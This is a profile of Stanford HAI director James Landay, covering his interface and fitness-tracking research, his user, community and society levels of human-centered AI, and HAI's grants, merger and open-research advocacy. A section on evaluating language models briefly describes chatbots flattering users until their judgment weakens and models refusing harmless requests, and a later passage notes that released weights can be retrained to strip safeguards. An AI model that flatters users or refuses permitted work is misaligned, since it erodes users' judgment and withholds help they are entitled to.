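# James Landay: leadership of Stanford HAI and views on AI

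## Landay's work in human-computer interaction and the founding of HAI, 1990 to 2023

James Landay is a professor of computer science at Stanford University and the Denning Director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which he helped found in 2019. The institute funds AI research across the university, runs courses and teaches policymakers about the technology. Stanford HAI's staff page, *James Landay*, lists his specialty as human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers. His work in the field has addressed why people stop wearing fitness trackers and how a designer can try out a screen before anyone has programmed it.

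The field's best-known method is user-centered design, which means studying the people who will use a product before building it, then testing versions with them. In the Stanford Engineering interview *James Landay*, Landay explains the method using the example of skin cancer. An engineer might have an AI system that spots skin cancer better than a doctor and look for somewhere to use it. A user-centered designer would first visit the clinic to find out whether the problem is mistaken diagnoses, slow diagnoses, or patients who need to check themselves at home.

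Landay acknowledges the method's limits. He says that university researchers usually already have a new technology in hand, and that it would be "a little dishonest" to claim they always start from users. He also considers finding out what people need more of an art than a science, because interviews with five or ten people can inspire a design but can't prove anything statistically. The tests of his own systems were also small.

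### Sketches that work

In Stanford HAI's profile *James Landay* (2024), Landay traces his interest in human-computer interaction to the early 1980s, when he was in high school and his father, an attorney and early computer user, kept asking him for help. At the University of California, Berkeley, he studied ways for people to program computers without learning a programming language. He received his bachelor's degree in 1990 and then went to Carnegie Mellon University for a doctorate.

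Landay's dissertation addressed a problem in the early stages of interface design. In the mid-1990s, designers could use interface builders, software for dragging finished buttons and menus onto a screen, but using one led them to settle colors, fonts and alignment while the basic structure was still open. Sketching on paper was quick, but the sketches weren't interactive, so a colleague had to "play computer" when someone tried out the design, swapping the sheets by hand.

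In *Interactive Sketching for the Early Stages of User Interface Design*, Landay (1996) proposed a program that combined the two, called SILK (Sketching Interfaces Like Krazy). As an illustration, he timed himself drawing one screen. It took 53 seconds on paper, 70 seconds in SILK with a mouse, and 329 seconds in a conventional builder, not counting the time to draw icons. These times are weak evidence because they cover only one screen, drawn by the person who wrote the software.

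In *Sketching Interfaces* (2001), Landay and Brad Myers, his former dissertation adviser, describe how SILK worked. The designer drew with a stylus or mouse, and the program classified each stroke as a rectangle, an ellipse, a straight line or a squiggle, which stood for text. The classifier had learned each shape from 15 to 20 examples. SILK then checked whether the new shape contained or was inside another, was close to another, or formed a row with others. A set of rules turned shapes into widgets, the working parts of an interface. For instance, a tall, thin rectangle with a smaller rectangle inside it became a scroll bar. SILK chose the rule with the highest confidence score and attached the matching behavior, so the designer could drag the scroll bar up and down while it still looked hand-drawn.

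SILK could recognize a sketched button, but the designer had to specify what pressing it should do. She did this by copying her sketches into a storyboard and drawing an arrow from the button to the next screen. Once she was happy with the result, SILK could replace the drawings with standard widgets and generate program code for them.

Landay and Myers tested SILK with six interface designers, while six graduate students played the engineers who would receive the designs. Each designer spent about an hour and a half designing a weather information system for travelers and produced two designs on average. Half of them revised a design while discussing it with an engineer. The designers rated SILK 6.2 out of 10. The software classified basic shapes correctly about 93% of the time but whole widgets only 69%, which visibly frustrated some of the designers. Landay and Myers conceded that any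 automatic widget recognition might hurt the design process more than it helped.

They also concluded that electronic sketching leads designers to focus on structure rather than visual detail. I would state this less strongly, because every designer in the test used SILK and none did the same task on paper or with a rival program. The test does show that designers could learn the tool in under an hour and produce something worth discussing.

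Landay taught at Berkeley from 1997 to 2003, according to an earlier Stanford University biography, *James Landay*. There he applied the idea to the web. DENIM let designers sketch a website and try out its interactive parts before anyone built them. A related tool, Suede, did something similar for voice interfaces. In 1998 he co-founded NetRaker, which sold web-based tools for evaluating how easily people could navigate a site. Keynote Systems bought the company in 2004.

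SILK "foreshadowed tools like Figma and Canva", two popular online design programs, according to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute*. SILK did come before both, and its storyboards would be familiar to anyone who has linked screens together in Figma to make a clickable mock-up. But Stanford, Landay's employer, offers no evidence that the makers of those programs built on SILK.

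Before Landay built SILK, people could already make interactive mock-ups in HyperCard and Director, although often with some programming. Ying Ying Wong, a designer at Apple, had scanned paper sketches into Director to add behavior to them. SILK differed by recognizing drawn widgets automatically, but this recognition was the part that worked least well in the test.

### Sensing what people do

In 2003 Landay moved to the University of Washington, where he stayed for ten years. Until 2006 he also directed Intel's research lab in Seattle. Xconomy's *Director of Intel Research Seattle Focuses on Game-Changing Technologies, Opening New Markets* describes the lab's work as exploratory research that would not reach Intel's products soon. Under Landay, the lab studied ubiquitous computing, which means building computers into everyday objects. The Seattle Times' *Intel Research seeks ways to put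 computer intelligence into everyday objects* (2004) reported that he led a team of 17 people who put computers in bracelets, gloves and bathmats.

One project aimed to help older people stay in their own homes. The team put radio tags on household items and gave the person a bracelet that detected which ones they handled. A machine learning model inferred the activity from the objects. For example, someone who handled a toothbrush and toothpaste was probably brushing their teeth. The lab also built a digital picture of the older person for relatives and other caregivers, with icons around the edge for medication, meals, exercise and social contact. Landay recalls that the families who tested it wanted it as a product right away.

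When phones generally had no GPS, the lab also developed software that estimated a device's position from nearby Wi-Fi access points. Stanford HAI credits Landay's team with open-source code that became the basis for similar software on early smartphones. That code is probably Place Lab, which LaMarca, Chawathe and colleagues (2005) presented in *Place Lab* as a cheap way to find a device's position from radio beacons. Landay, whose credit here is as the lab's director, is not among that paper's 14 authors.

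### UbiFit and its field studies

UbiFit, the best-tested of these systems, came out of the same Seattle research. It was meant to help people who wanted to exercise regularly but weren't managing it. *Activity Sensing in the Wild* (Consolvo, McDonald et al., 2008) describes the version the team gave to volunteers. Sunny Consolvo led the research, and Landay was the last of the paper's 12 authors.

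The user wore a pager-sized box at the waist. The box used a motion sensor and barometer to infer whether the person was walking, running, cycling, or using an elliptical trainer or stair machine. It sent its estimates four times a second to a phone, which smoothed them into recognizable activities, such as a 22-minute walk. The phone's background picture was a garden. Each exercise session added a flower, whose type depended on the kind of exercise, and a large butterfly appeared when the user met the week's goal. Flowers did not wilt when the user was inactive, and without any exercise the garden stayed bare under a blue sky.

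Landay reasoned that people glance at their phones a hundred or more times a day, so a picture there could remind them of a goal without making them open an app and read a graph.

Twelve people in the Seattle area used the system for about three weeks. They recorded 532 activities. The device detected 207 of these, and the participants typed in the other 325, many of which, like yoga, the device could not recognize. It was especially prone to reporting cycling during housework, shopping and car rides. Participants reacted differently to errors that standard accuracy measures count as the same kind of mistake. One woman was delighted to receive flowers for her housework, but a "bike ride" recorded while someone was driving damaged people's trust in the device.

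Participants in the three-week trial said that the garden motivated them, but without a comparison group the trial couldn't show whether it changed what they did. *Flowers or a robot army?* (Consolvo, Klasnja and colleagues, 2008) tested this in a three-month field experiment over the winter holidays of 2007 and 2008, with 28 participants divided among three versions of the system. According to Consolvo's project page, *UbiFit*, people who had the garden kept up their physical activity, even in holiday weeks, while activity dropped significantly among those without it. So the display seems to have prevented a decline, a more modest effect than getting people to exercise more. The size of the effect remains uncertain because each group was small and the study covered only one winter. The paper won a 10-year impact award at its conference in 2018.

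Stanford says that UbiFit "anticipated the Fitbit and Apple Watch" and dates it to the early 2000s, several years too early to match the published trials. UbiFit came before both products, but it was not the first wearable tracker. The 2008 paper lists products already on sale: pedometers, a Nokia phone that detected walking and running, and a BodyMedia armband that estimated calories, steps and sleep. UbiFit's contribution was to tell several kinds of exercise apart and to show the result where people would see it anyway. Landay goes further than Stanford and says that Fitbit picked up some of his team's metaphors, but he gives no details.

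He also thinks the companies missed the more important lesson, about how feedback changes behavior. According to figures he cites, a third of people give up devices like the Fitbit within three months and half within six, often because the tracker reminds them of what they aren't doing. His later app, WhoIsZuki, replaced the weekly garden with a 13-chapter illustrated story that advances as the user exercises. At the time of the interview, his group was still trying to show that this kept people going for longer.

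### From Washington to Stanford

Landay's other project at the University of Washington was DUB (Design, Use, Build), a community of researchers from different departments who wanted to improve people's experience of technology. He says that it led to new hiring across four departments, grew to more than a hundred people and made the university's HCI program, by his own ranking, one of the top two in the world. The experience of getting separate departments to work together helped prepare him for what he did next.

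After a year at Cornell Tech in New York, Landay joined Stanford in 2014. During a sabbatical a few years earlier, he had decided that health, education and the environment were the areas that mattered most for the future, and he had shifted his work to them by the time he arrived. He reasoned that most research has little effect on the world, so if he got lucky, "at least I should be doing something important."

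The Smart Primer is Landay's main education project. The idea comes from *The Diamond Age*, a 1995 novel by Neal Stephenson in which a young girl gets an electronic book that teaches her reading, science and self-defense through a story that adapts to her life. Landay read it as a graduate student and thought the AI such a book required was impossible. In 2010, on sabbatical in China, he saw the first iPad and decided the hardware, at least, now existed. At Stanford, he and a group of undergraduates read the novel together and wrote a specification based on it, leaving out features that only served the plot.

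The prototypes are for children aged about six to twelve, especially those who find ordinary school boring. In one story, the child becomes Archimedes' apprentice and helps find out whether the king's crown is really gold by experimenting with real water and containers. A chatbot helps when the child gets stuck. The child doesn't have to master a topic to continue, because the dean of Stanford's education school advised Landay to aim for exposure instead.

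The harder problem is personalization, which requires the software to estimate what a child knows and choose what comes next. Landay reported that the early stories worked well for some children but not for others. In 2024, ten years into the project, he expected to need another five to ten years, even though generative AI could by then write and illustrate a story for a particular student.

### The founding of HAI

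By the late 2010s, Landay had used machine learning for years, though AI was not his main research field. In 2019 he founded Stanford HAI with Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who helped create the image database ImageNet; John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost; and Chris Manning, another computer scientist. Their founding principle was that Stanford should help develop AI and also lead discussion of what it means to be human alongside it.

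HAI is a research institute at Stanford. It gives grants to scholars in fields including engineering, medicine, and the humanities, houses research centers, runs an AI boot camp for the US Congress, and publishes the AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI.

Landay insisted that the institute's name include "human-centered," a term he took from his own field, which is often called human-centered computing. At first he was content to let colleagues use it however they liked, but he came to think the institute needed a shared definition that covered communities and society as well as users.

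His early role was to run the institute's research. Stanford HAI's *James Landay Recognized for ACM SIGCHI Lifetime Research Award* (2024) calls him vice director and says that he "leads all research efforts", but doesn't say when he took on either responsibility. He was therefore vice director by February 2024, and he became co-director by that August. The award, for a lifetime of research, came from the HCI branch of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. The same branch elected him to its academy in 2011, and the ACM made him a fellow in 2016, according to Stanford University's *James Landay*. From 2010 to 2016 he also sat on the committee that advises the US National Science Foundation on computing research.

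## What Landay means by human-centered AI

In March 2019, Landay's idea of human-centered AI was mostly about interfaces. In an essay for Stanford HAI, *Smart Interfaces for Human-Centered AI* (2019), he argues that people's relationship with AI depends as much on its interface as on its underlying abilities. He writes that most software either left every decision to the user or automated the task fully and shut the user out. He wanted something in between that felt more like a conversation. For example, someone might point at a rug across the room and ask Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, what a similar one would cost. Alexa could order a rug when given a clear command but couldn't tell what a user was pointing at.

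Landay's model was Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the computer mouse in 1968 and wanted computers to augment human intelligence. Landay asked researchers to find new metaphors for AI, like windows and the desktop for personal computers, and then develop reusable design patterns and guidelines for using them. But nearly all the people he discusses in the essay are users. For example, he imagines an office that reads workers' posture, voice and breathing and adjusts the lights to their mood, but he doesn't consider what a visitor or a delivery driver would think of it.

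Landay is still interested in interfaces. According to Stanford HAI, he spoke to *Fast Company* in October 2025 about how AI labs need to invest more in product design. But by then he had been arguing for three years that good design for users was not enough.

In November 2022, Landay hosted a conference for HAI called AI in the Loop: Humans in Charge. The title reverses "human in the loop," the usual term for an AI system that takes feedback or decisions from a person at certain stages. Stanford HAI's slogan was that people are in charge and AI is in the loop. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022) reports that Landay told the audience that designers did not yet know how to make AI systems have a positive impact on people. He suggested that they start by analyzing each system at the user, community and society levels.

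### Who designers consult, and when

Landay soon turned the three levels into a definition. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes him as saying that human-centered AI must be "user-centered, community-centered, and societally-centered." He gave a fuller version in a February 2024 lecture. In the slides, *"AI for Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2024), he defines human-centered AI by the people designers study when they look for problems, develop solutions and evaluate the results. The lecture's abstract, on Stanford HAI's event page, adds a method and a time for each level.

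| Level | Whom designers consider | Method | Stage of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | People who operate the system | Studying their needs and abilities, then testing versions with them | Repeatedly, as the design develops |
| Community | Other people the system affects | Participatory design, in which these people help shape the system | Early |
| Society | Everyone in a city or region, for example | Forecasting the system's wider effects and reducing the harmful ones | Throughout |

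This requires a team that includes technologists, designers, social scientists, humanists, community members, and experts in the relevant field, such as medicine or law, from the beginning. In a 2025 talk at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, Landay said that computer scientists and engineers "have no training to think about community or society." He also said that AI needs this wider approach more than earlier software did because it has more side effects on people who aren't using it, according to MBZUAI's *Reimagining AI design for a more human-centered future* (2025).

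Value sensitive design and design justice, which Landay's slides list as related work, are established approaches that predate his definition and extend beyond the user. He wants to add a single design process that covers all three levels.

The levels in the table also differ in who takes part. Users test the product and community members help design it, but nobody consults society as a whole, and experts instead forecast what will happen to it.

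### The self-driving car

Landay's standard example is the self-driving car. In ordinary user-centered design, the user is the driver, so designers need to know what drivers want and can do before they decide what to show on the console.

The community is everyone else on or near the road, including cyclists, pedestrians, and the drivers of other cars, self-driving or not. The car can injure them even though they never chose it. Landay wants designers to make sure from the start that the car works with these people around it.

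At the level of society, designers have to ask how the car's success would affect a whole city or region. Landay tells them to talk to transportation experts and cites a study from Texas that predicted worse congestion because people would move farther from work.

Here the levels conflict. Suppose the car never hits a cyclist and is so comfortable that an hour's commute no longer bothers anyone. The better the car is for its user, the more reason people have to live far from work, and the worse the city's traffic gets. On his slide for this level, Landay asks whether to "build better public transit instead?"

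He leaves that question open, and his method has no rule for settling it. Even with a rule, a car company's design team couldn't settle it, because the team can change the console or make the car give cyclists more room but doesn't control a city's transit budget. The forecast would be most useful to a government, and product teams don't usually include one. Landay argues that teams should still make the forecast, because people can only make good long-term decisions if they consider the effects on society near the start.

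### Why a good cause isn't enough

"AI for good" usually means applying AI to a socially valuable field, such as health or education. Landay objects that the field does not determine whether the system will help anyone. In his lecture, he said such projects can go wrong because the AI fails or because it works but solves the wrong problem.

Landay cites COVID-19 models as an example of failure. In 2020, AI experts built hundreds of models to diagnose the disease or predict which patients were at risk. Laure Wynants, an epidemiologist at Maastricht University, led a review of 232 of them. Her team found none fit for clinical use and only two with potential for further development, The Stanford Daily reported. This is good evidence that working on an important problem doesn't make an AI system useful. It is weaker evidence for Landay's remedy, because bad data or poor statistics can ruin a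 model even when its developers consult many doctors and patients.

Landay's example of solving the wrong problem came from radiology, where people often ask whether AI will replace radiologists. He quoted his Stanford colleague Curt Langlotz, who thinks that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't. If Langlotz is right, a team that tries to build an artificial radiologist has misjudged what hospitals need, even if its software reads scans well.

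An AI researcher who picks a health topic isn't doing human-centered work, in Landay's sense, unless they also consider how the system will affect doctors, patients and society at large. He says the same of a sociologist who studies an algorithm's effect on workers only after an employer has put it in place.

In McKinsey's interview *The case for human-centered AI*, Landay gave practical reasons for putting social scientists, humanists and ethicists on a product's original team. Problems are much cheaper to fix early in design than after release, and these experts would find them sooner. As colleagues, they would also have more influence than the safety and responsible-AI teams that check products before launch. Those teams lack the standing to stop a release, he said, and companies have "a lot of incentive to just push something out the door." He pointed to computer vision systems that could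 not recognize Black women. The fault wasn't very hard to fix, he said, but companies found it only after they had released the systems and faced public criticism.

That is a fair argument against studying harm only after deployment, but some harms are hard to see before then. At the 2022 conference, Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University described a casino that had replaced its bartenders with machines. The cocktail servers complained that the drinks were poor and the machines were slow, that they had to send in smaller orders to avoid contamination, and that they earned less in tips. A designer who talked to the servers beforehand might have predicted the lost tips, but probably not the contamination. Landay seems to accept this, since in his 2025 talk he called for responsible design "before, during and after" a system's development.

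### Landay's own projects

In the 2024 lecture, Landay applied his definition to his own group's research on smart buildings, a real version of the office he had imagined in 2019. In a lab study with 412 participants, the group had varied a room's materials, its light and the diversity of the people in its images, and found that natural materials and windows reduced stress. The next step was to use AI and data from buildings and personal devices to measure stress, creativity and physical activity. The researchers made participation voluntary and studied privacy, but Landay described this approach on a slide as "only user-centered."

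The group also ran workshops where people of different backgrounds imagined how a smart building might affect them. Landay's revised list of those affected included delivery people, visitors, food vendors outside, and people with disabilities they don't wish to disclose. At the level of society, he asked who gets access to such expensive buildings. Older adults also designed technology. One group wanted a red button that stops everything, and another proposed a doorway device that would detect whether a caregiver was leaving with more money than they brought. Landay presented these as ideas rather than as changes to a building.

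His group's fitness coaches are a harder test, because they are AI for health and the group has published detailed evaluations. *GPTCoach* (Jörke, Vainio and colleagues, 2024), which Landay co-wrote, describes a chatbot built on GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. The researchers first interviewed 12 health professionals, including coaches, personal trainers and physical therapists, and 10 people who might want coaching. The professionals said they help clients find their own solutions rather than handing them out.

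LLMs tend to do the opposite, so the team split the work into steps. One set of prompts kept the conversation on the topics of an established Stanford coaching program. Another had the model choose a strategy from motivational interviewing, a counseling style that draws out a person's own reasons to change, before writing its reply. A third had the model decide whether to bring in data from the person's phone or watch.

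Sixteen people each used GPTCoach in a single one-hour session. They rated how supported they felt at 4.8 out of 5 and how motivated they were to change at 4.0. Trained coders judged that 93% of the chatbot's coded behaviors were either consistent with motivational interviewing or neutral. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI coaching*, Landay recalls saying when he first tried it, "This could be a product right now." But one session can't show whether anybody exercised more, and he said the true goal was a controlled study lasting three to six months.

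The group has since run a shorter study. In *Bloom* (2025), Jörke, Chung and colleagues put the chatbot inside a phone app with weekly plans, reminders and a garden on the lock screen, much like UbiFit's. In the four-week study, they randomly assigned 26 people to the full app and 28 to a version with those features but no LLM.

Both groups became much more active. The share of people who met the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 31% to 74% with the LLM and from 41% to 71% without it. Across both groups, daily steps increased by about 1,680. The LLM brought no clear extra benefit. The estimated difference in daily steps was about 690 in favor of the simpler app, but the study was too small to rule out chance, and Jörke and colleagues say that detecting a small difference would take hundreds of participants. The volunteers were also paid, which probably made the gains larger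 than they would be in ordinary use.

The LLM's advantages were in how people felt. Among LLM users, belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 in the other group. They also described more enjoyment and less guilt about missed workouts. The researchers did not run significance tests on these survey answers. People in both groups mostly credited the plans, reminders and garden with keeping them going. One participant complained that the AI "was talking me out of doing the work."

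At Davos in 2026, Landay told the consulting firm BCG that a forthcoming paper on a fitness coach "showed how well this can work." If he meant Bloom, as seems likely, that is too generous. The study shows that an app with good plans and reminders can get volunteers moving for a month, but not whether the LLM adds anything.

Both projects are thorough at the user level but go only a little beyond it. The GPTCoach team interviewed coaches, whose livelihoods such a product might affect, but mainly to learn how they coach. For Bloom, the team asked four experts about safety and built filters for risks such as overexertion and eating disorders. Jörke and colleagues also warn that users could become attached to a chatbot or rely on it too much, and that their participants, who all owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch, were richer and better educated than average. They recommend recruiting through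 communities to avoid widening health inequalities. These are the right concerns under Landay's definition, but neither study investigated what an AI coach would do to a community or to society. That may be reasonable for a prototype with 54 users, but it means that neither project shows all three levels at work.

### What to measure besides benchmark scores

Bloom also shows why the choice of measure matters. GPTCoach did very well on conversation quality, but Bloom, its successor, had no clear advantage when people used it at home. Landay and four Stanford colleagues make a general case for this kind of test in everyday use in a report for companies that HAI released in July 2026. Zhao, Ziems and colleagues argue in *Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) that standard benchmarks assess LLMs the way exams assess students, with fixed questions and a single score. Test questions leak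 into the training data, and the scores miss much of what matters to users. Human ratings are more direct, but they are expensive and inconsistent, and the raters often don't resemble the product's users.

In addition to benchmarks, the report recommends pilots, field experiments, interviews and long-term studies of how an LLM affects people's productivity, decisions, skills and well-being. It also points to "centaur evaluations," in which a person and an LLM work on a task together and are scored as a pair, so a model that gives excellent answers but confuses its user would do badly.

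Long-term studies matter because some harms build up slowly. A chatbot that flatters its users may seem harmless in any one conversation and still weaken their judgment over a year. Zhao and colleagues also list loss of skills, overreliance and emotional dependence. But they argue that avoiding harm is not enough, because a model that refuses harmless requests also fails its users.

The report's list of people to consider is wider than the one in the car example. It includes the workers who label training data, the people whose writing went into it, and patients whose doctors consult an LLM. The report recommends that companies audit their data for groups it leaves out, make someone responsible for the whole life of a product, including the decision to withdraw it, and invest in interaction design as well as more capable models. This last recommendation is close to what Landay wrote in 2019.

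### Objections

A designer who wants to consult a community has to decide who speaks for it. The older adults in Landay's workshop wanted protection from theft by caregivers, but a caregiver might call the same doorway device surveillance. Whoever picks the participants strongly influences the answer. The problem is worse for society, where unelected experts do the forecasting. In practice, many researchers focus on the user instead. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* notes that, for LLMs, human-centered evaluation has come to mean collecting feedback from individuals.

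One good reply is to work with organizations that already represent people. Forlizzi's team studied hotel and casino automation with Unite Here, a hospitality workers' union, which can speak for its members in a way a few volunteers can't. But pedestrians have no such union. Another reply is that consultation is worth doing even when it produces no agreement, because it reveals conflicts designers would otherwise miss. Genevieve Bell of the Australian National University told the 2022 conference that teams should look for "productive discomfort." For society as a whole, *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) cites the idea of keeping "society in the loop," meaning that an AI system should reflect a society's ethical values and regulations, which gives legislators a role that designers can't fill.

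Landay has since broadened the question of who gets a say to include people in other countries. In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), he says that human-centered AI "needs to be shaped with diverse communities, not imposed on them," and describes partnerships in Asia, the Middle East and Europe. These partnerships are with universities, so reaching the communities themselves remains difficult.

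Money is a harder problem. A company can learn through consultation that its product will harm people, but consultation can't make it give up the revenue. Landay's proposal to put ethicists on product teams would help when a fix is cheap, as it was for the vision systems, but an ethicist is unlikely to persuade a carmaker to drop its cars in favor of buses.

Landay looks to the law as well as persuasion. He told McKinsey that doing harm with AI should have legal consequences, which would deter bad actors and make other companies more careful. Zhao and colleagues appeal to companies' self-interest. They predict that as models become equally capable, companies will compete on how well products serve people, and that products which mislead users or erode their skills will raise support and liability costs and damage companies' reputations. This may be true when business customers can measure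 the results and switch suppliers. It is less convincing for emotional dependence, which can keep a customer paying. Their report gives no sales or profit figures to test the prediction.

It is also unclear how anyone would know whether the method works. Landay claims that designing at all three levels makes harmful AI less likely. The obvious test would be to give similar projects to teams using his process and teams using ordinary user-centered design, then compare the products. Neither Landay's lecture nor the 2026 report includes such a comparison. Effects on users and communities could show up within months, but a forecast about urban traffic might take decades to check, and it could never be checked if the city built trains instead.

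Landay acknowledges that the method is unfinished. In 2022 he said that designers were "in the early days" of finding the right processes, and in 2025 that they were "in the really early days." In May 2026 he said HAI still needed to develop tools for community- and society-centered design. In the meantime, he suggests, designers can start by talking to people beyond their direct users.

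## Landay's leadership of HAI since 2024

Landay was vice director of HAI in February 2024. Stanford HAI first called him co-director in a news listing dated July 30, 2024, and he became sole director around early 2026.

The new title may have been temporary at first. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Leadership* page listed him as acting co-director alongside John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who was on leave from the computer science department. Landay may have been covering for Li, but the page still listed her as co-director without explaining his title. Stanford HAI left "acting" out of his title when it announced a round of research grants in 2024.

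By the end of 2025, all three were signing documents as co-directors. HAI last called Landay a co-director in an essay dated February 17, 2026, and a listing dated April 2 gives his title as director, so he probably became sole director in February or March. On May 4, Stanford University wrote that he was "continuing as Denning Director," while HAI introduced him as "newly appointed." These descriptions can both be right, because he already ran HAI and Stanford was announcing a larger institute under the same name.

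### Grants and policy training

In The Stanford Daily's *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* (2024), Landay said HAI had funded projects by more than 400 faculty members in its first five years. By May 2026, its grants since 2019 totaled $60 million.

Nearly half of that went through the Hoffman-Yee grant program, which is funded by the philanthropists Reid Hoffman and Michelle Yee. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Research Teams Receive New Hoffman-Yee Grant Funding for 2025* puts the program's total at $27.6 million. According to Stanford HAI's *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants*, each winning team receives up to $500,000 in its first year and can receive up to $2 million more over the next two years. Teams compete for the second sum through a public presentation, a private interview and a progress report, and five of the 2024 winners received it.

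In November 2026, seven new teams won a total of $3.5 million for projects in medicine, science, law and education. In its call for proposals, *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, Stanford University had expressed particular interest in scientific discovery, education and robotics. The interest in robotics fits a partnership with the Stanford Robotics Center that Landay began co-leading in the fall of 2024 to make sure people deploy AI-driven robots safely.

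Landay also counts it as a success that congressional staff from across the political spectrum have come to Stanford to learn about AI. The institute lobbies them too. In 2024, Li and HAI's executive director, Russell Wald, told about 200 staffers in a Senate office building that universities could not afford basic research on generative AI, according to TheWrap's *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They're Fighting To Change That*.

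As a remedy, they proposed a national AI research resource, which would give academics computing power and data. The Stanford Daily reported in November 2024 that Congress had passed a bill to create it and that Landay called HAI a driving force behind the bill. Congress does not seem to have passed it, since Landay and his colleagues were still asking the government thirteen months later to write the resource into law and fund it fully. HAI's influence is easier to believe, since it was among the first to call for such a resource.

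The institute's most public product is still the AI Index. In a November 2026 update, its researchers reported that investment in AI had passed $1 trillion and that public opinion and effects on jobs were more uneven than they had thought. In October 2026, HAI's Digital Economy Lab released dashboards that track how AI adoption is changing employment.

### The merger with Stanford Data Science

In May 2026, Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, an initiative that the statistician Emmanuel Candès had launched. HAI brought its network of scholars, grants and a program for corporate partners. Stanford Data Science brought fellowships for early-career researchers, centers in fields such as astrophysics and sustainability, and Marlowe, a computing cluster that Stanford University's *Human-Centered AI at Stanford* describes as a $30 million supercomputer.

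Landay argued that HAI and Stanford Data Science needed each other. Research on health care, education or the origins of the universe often requires large datasets, some of them sensitive, and enough computing power to apply AI to them. HAI had experts on how AI affects people, while Stanford Data Science had more of the infrastructure.

The combined institute has three areas of work, which Stanford calls pillars. The first is using AI and data science to make discoveries in other fields. The second is changing education, from schools to lifelong learning. The third is studying and shaping AI's effects on society. Landay includes in this third pillar his design methods and research on how AI is changing jobs and the way companies organize work.

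The merger also settled who does what:

- Landay runs the institute as its only faculty director.
- Li keeps the title of founding director and advises Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, on AI across all seven of the university's schools.
- John Hennessy, a former Stanford president, chairs HAI's advisory council with Li and helps the institute find money and other resources.
- Candès became an associate director responsible for computing.
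- Etchemendy stayed on as a senior fellow and adviser.

Landay's main plan for the new institute is what he calls "team science at scale," which he contrasts with the traditional academic lab of about five people. In teams of 20 to 30, professors, postdocs and graduate students would work with professional research engineers, data scientists, program managers and designers. Students would learn to build large AI systems by working on them with experienced engineers.

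The plan will be expensive. A team of 25 that won a Hoffman-Yee grant and later received the full extra $2 million would have about $830,000 a year, or $33,000 per person, which wouldn't cover an engineer's salary. A grant doesn't have to cover everyone, because universities already pay professors and support many students in other ways, but HAI's largest grants could still support only part of such a team. Landay would need much more money from donors, companies or the government to make these teams common.

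### The case for open research

Landay thinks universities should do this work in the open. He made the case with Etchemendy, Li and Chris Manning in Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025). They wrote that companies were withdrawing from open science. Meta had announced deep cuts to its basic research unit, and Google DeepMind had stopped publishing technical details of its leading models and was holding back some papers for six months.

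Their central argument is that if companies now keep their results secret, researchers will duplicate each other's work and progress will slow. They base this on the field's history. Researchers shared the back-propagation algorithm, a basic method for training neural networks, in the 1980s, and later shared datasets such as ImageNet and software such as PyTorch. Other people used and improved this work, students learned from it, and companies turned it into products.

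This is good evidence for openness but weaker evidence for universities. Two of the software libraries on the essay's list, TensorFlow and PyTorch, came from Google and Facebook, so companies can also do open science when it suits them. According to the essay, universities are still more dependable because they don't exist mainly to make money for shareholders, so they have less reason to stop sharing when competition increases.

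Landay and his coauthors also conclude that universities lack the computing power, data and engineers to train enough experts in large models. They cite reports that Meta offered top AI researchers $100 million or more. The shortage may be real, but these offers are weak evidence of it because they went to a few of the most sought-after people in the field. Companies might bid just as high for those people even if universities trained ten times as many graduates.

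In May 2026, Landay added that you can't tell whether AI systems are safe or harmful "if you don't know what's in them." He also thought the work had become more urgent, because AI was changing life faster than HAI's founders had expected and there was less time to shape it.

He and seven Stanford colleagues had already made requests to the US government based on the case. In Stanford HAI's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025), a response to the White House science office, they proposed that universities, government and companies form a consortium to share data, computing power, staff and specially built open models. It would have dedicated labs modeled on the national laboratories, such as the SLAC particle accelerator laboratory at Stanford. They also proposed that anyone who receives public funding for AI development be required to release their software and datasets.

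The obvious difficulty is computing power. In *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) found that companies had over 1,000 times as much computing power as universities and built models 50 times larger. No university could build a system that matched the best from industry. According to TheWrap, Stanford had 300 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, in 2024, while Microsoft was going to have 1.8 million.

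Marlowe helps, but a $30 million machine doesn't close that gap. Landay's consortium might narrow it if companies contributed computing power and staff. The return proposed in the response is a better supply of trained graduates, which may not persuade a company to help build a free competitor to its own product.

Universities can do a lot of useful research without matching the companies' computing power, though. At HAI's fall conference in November 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said he had never seen such a gap between AI's capabilities and "what's actually on the ground," according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Future Is Still a Choice*. To find out why hospitals or schools get less from AI than they could, researchers mostly need access to those institutions. The lack of computing power is a bigger problem for the December response's claim that universities must take a leading role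 in developing the most advanced AI.

The other difficulty is misuse, which neither the essay nor the response discusses. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer watching and can train it further to remove its safeguards. The developer can't take the weights back. The risk depends on what researchers release. A set of labeled photographs is unlikely to help anyone commit a serious crime. But the consortium would build open models with resources comparable to industry's, and if it succeeded, some of those models might be dangerous if misused.

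Landay doesn't fully answer this with his safety argument. Open models let outside researchers look for flaws that a company might miss or hide, but a developer could also give independent auditors access to its weights and training data without publishing either. A requirement to release everything would need at least an exception for models that fail safety tests, and the December response doesn't include one.

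### Advice to governments on AI sovereignty

Landay also recommends open models to governments that worry about relying on foreign technology. Many of them now say they want AI sovereignty, which roughly means control over the AI systems, data and computing their countries depend on. He co-wrote two papers on the subject in 2026.

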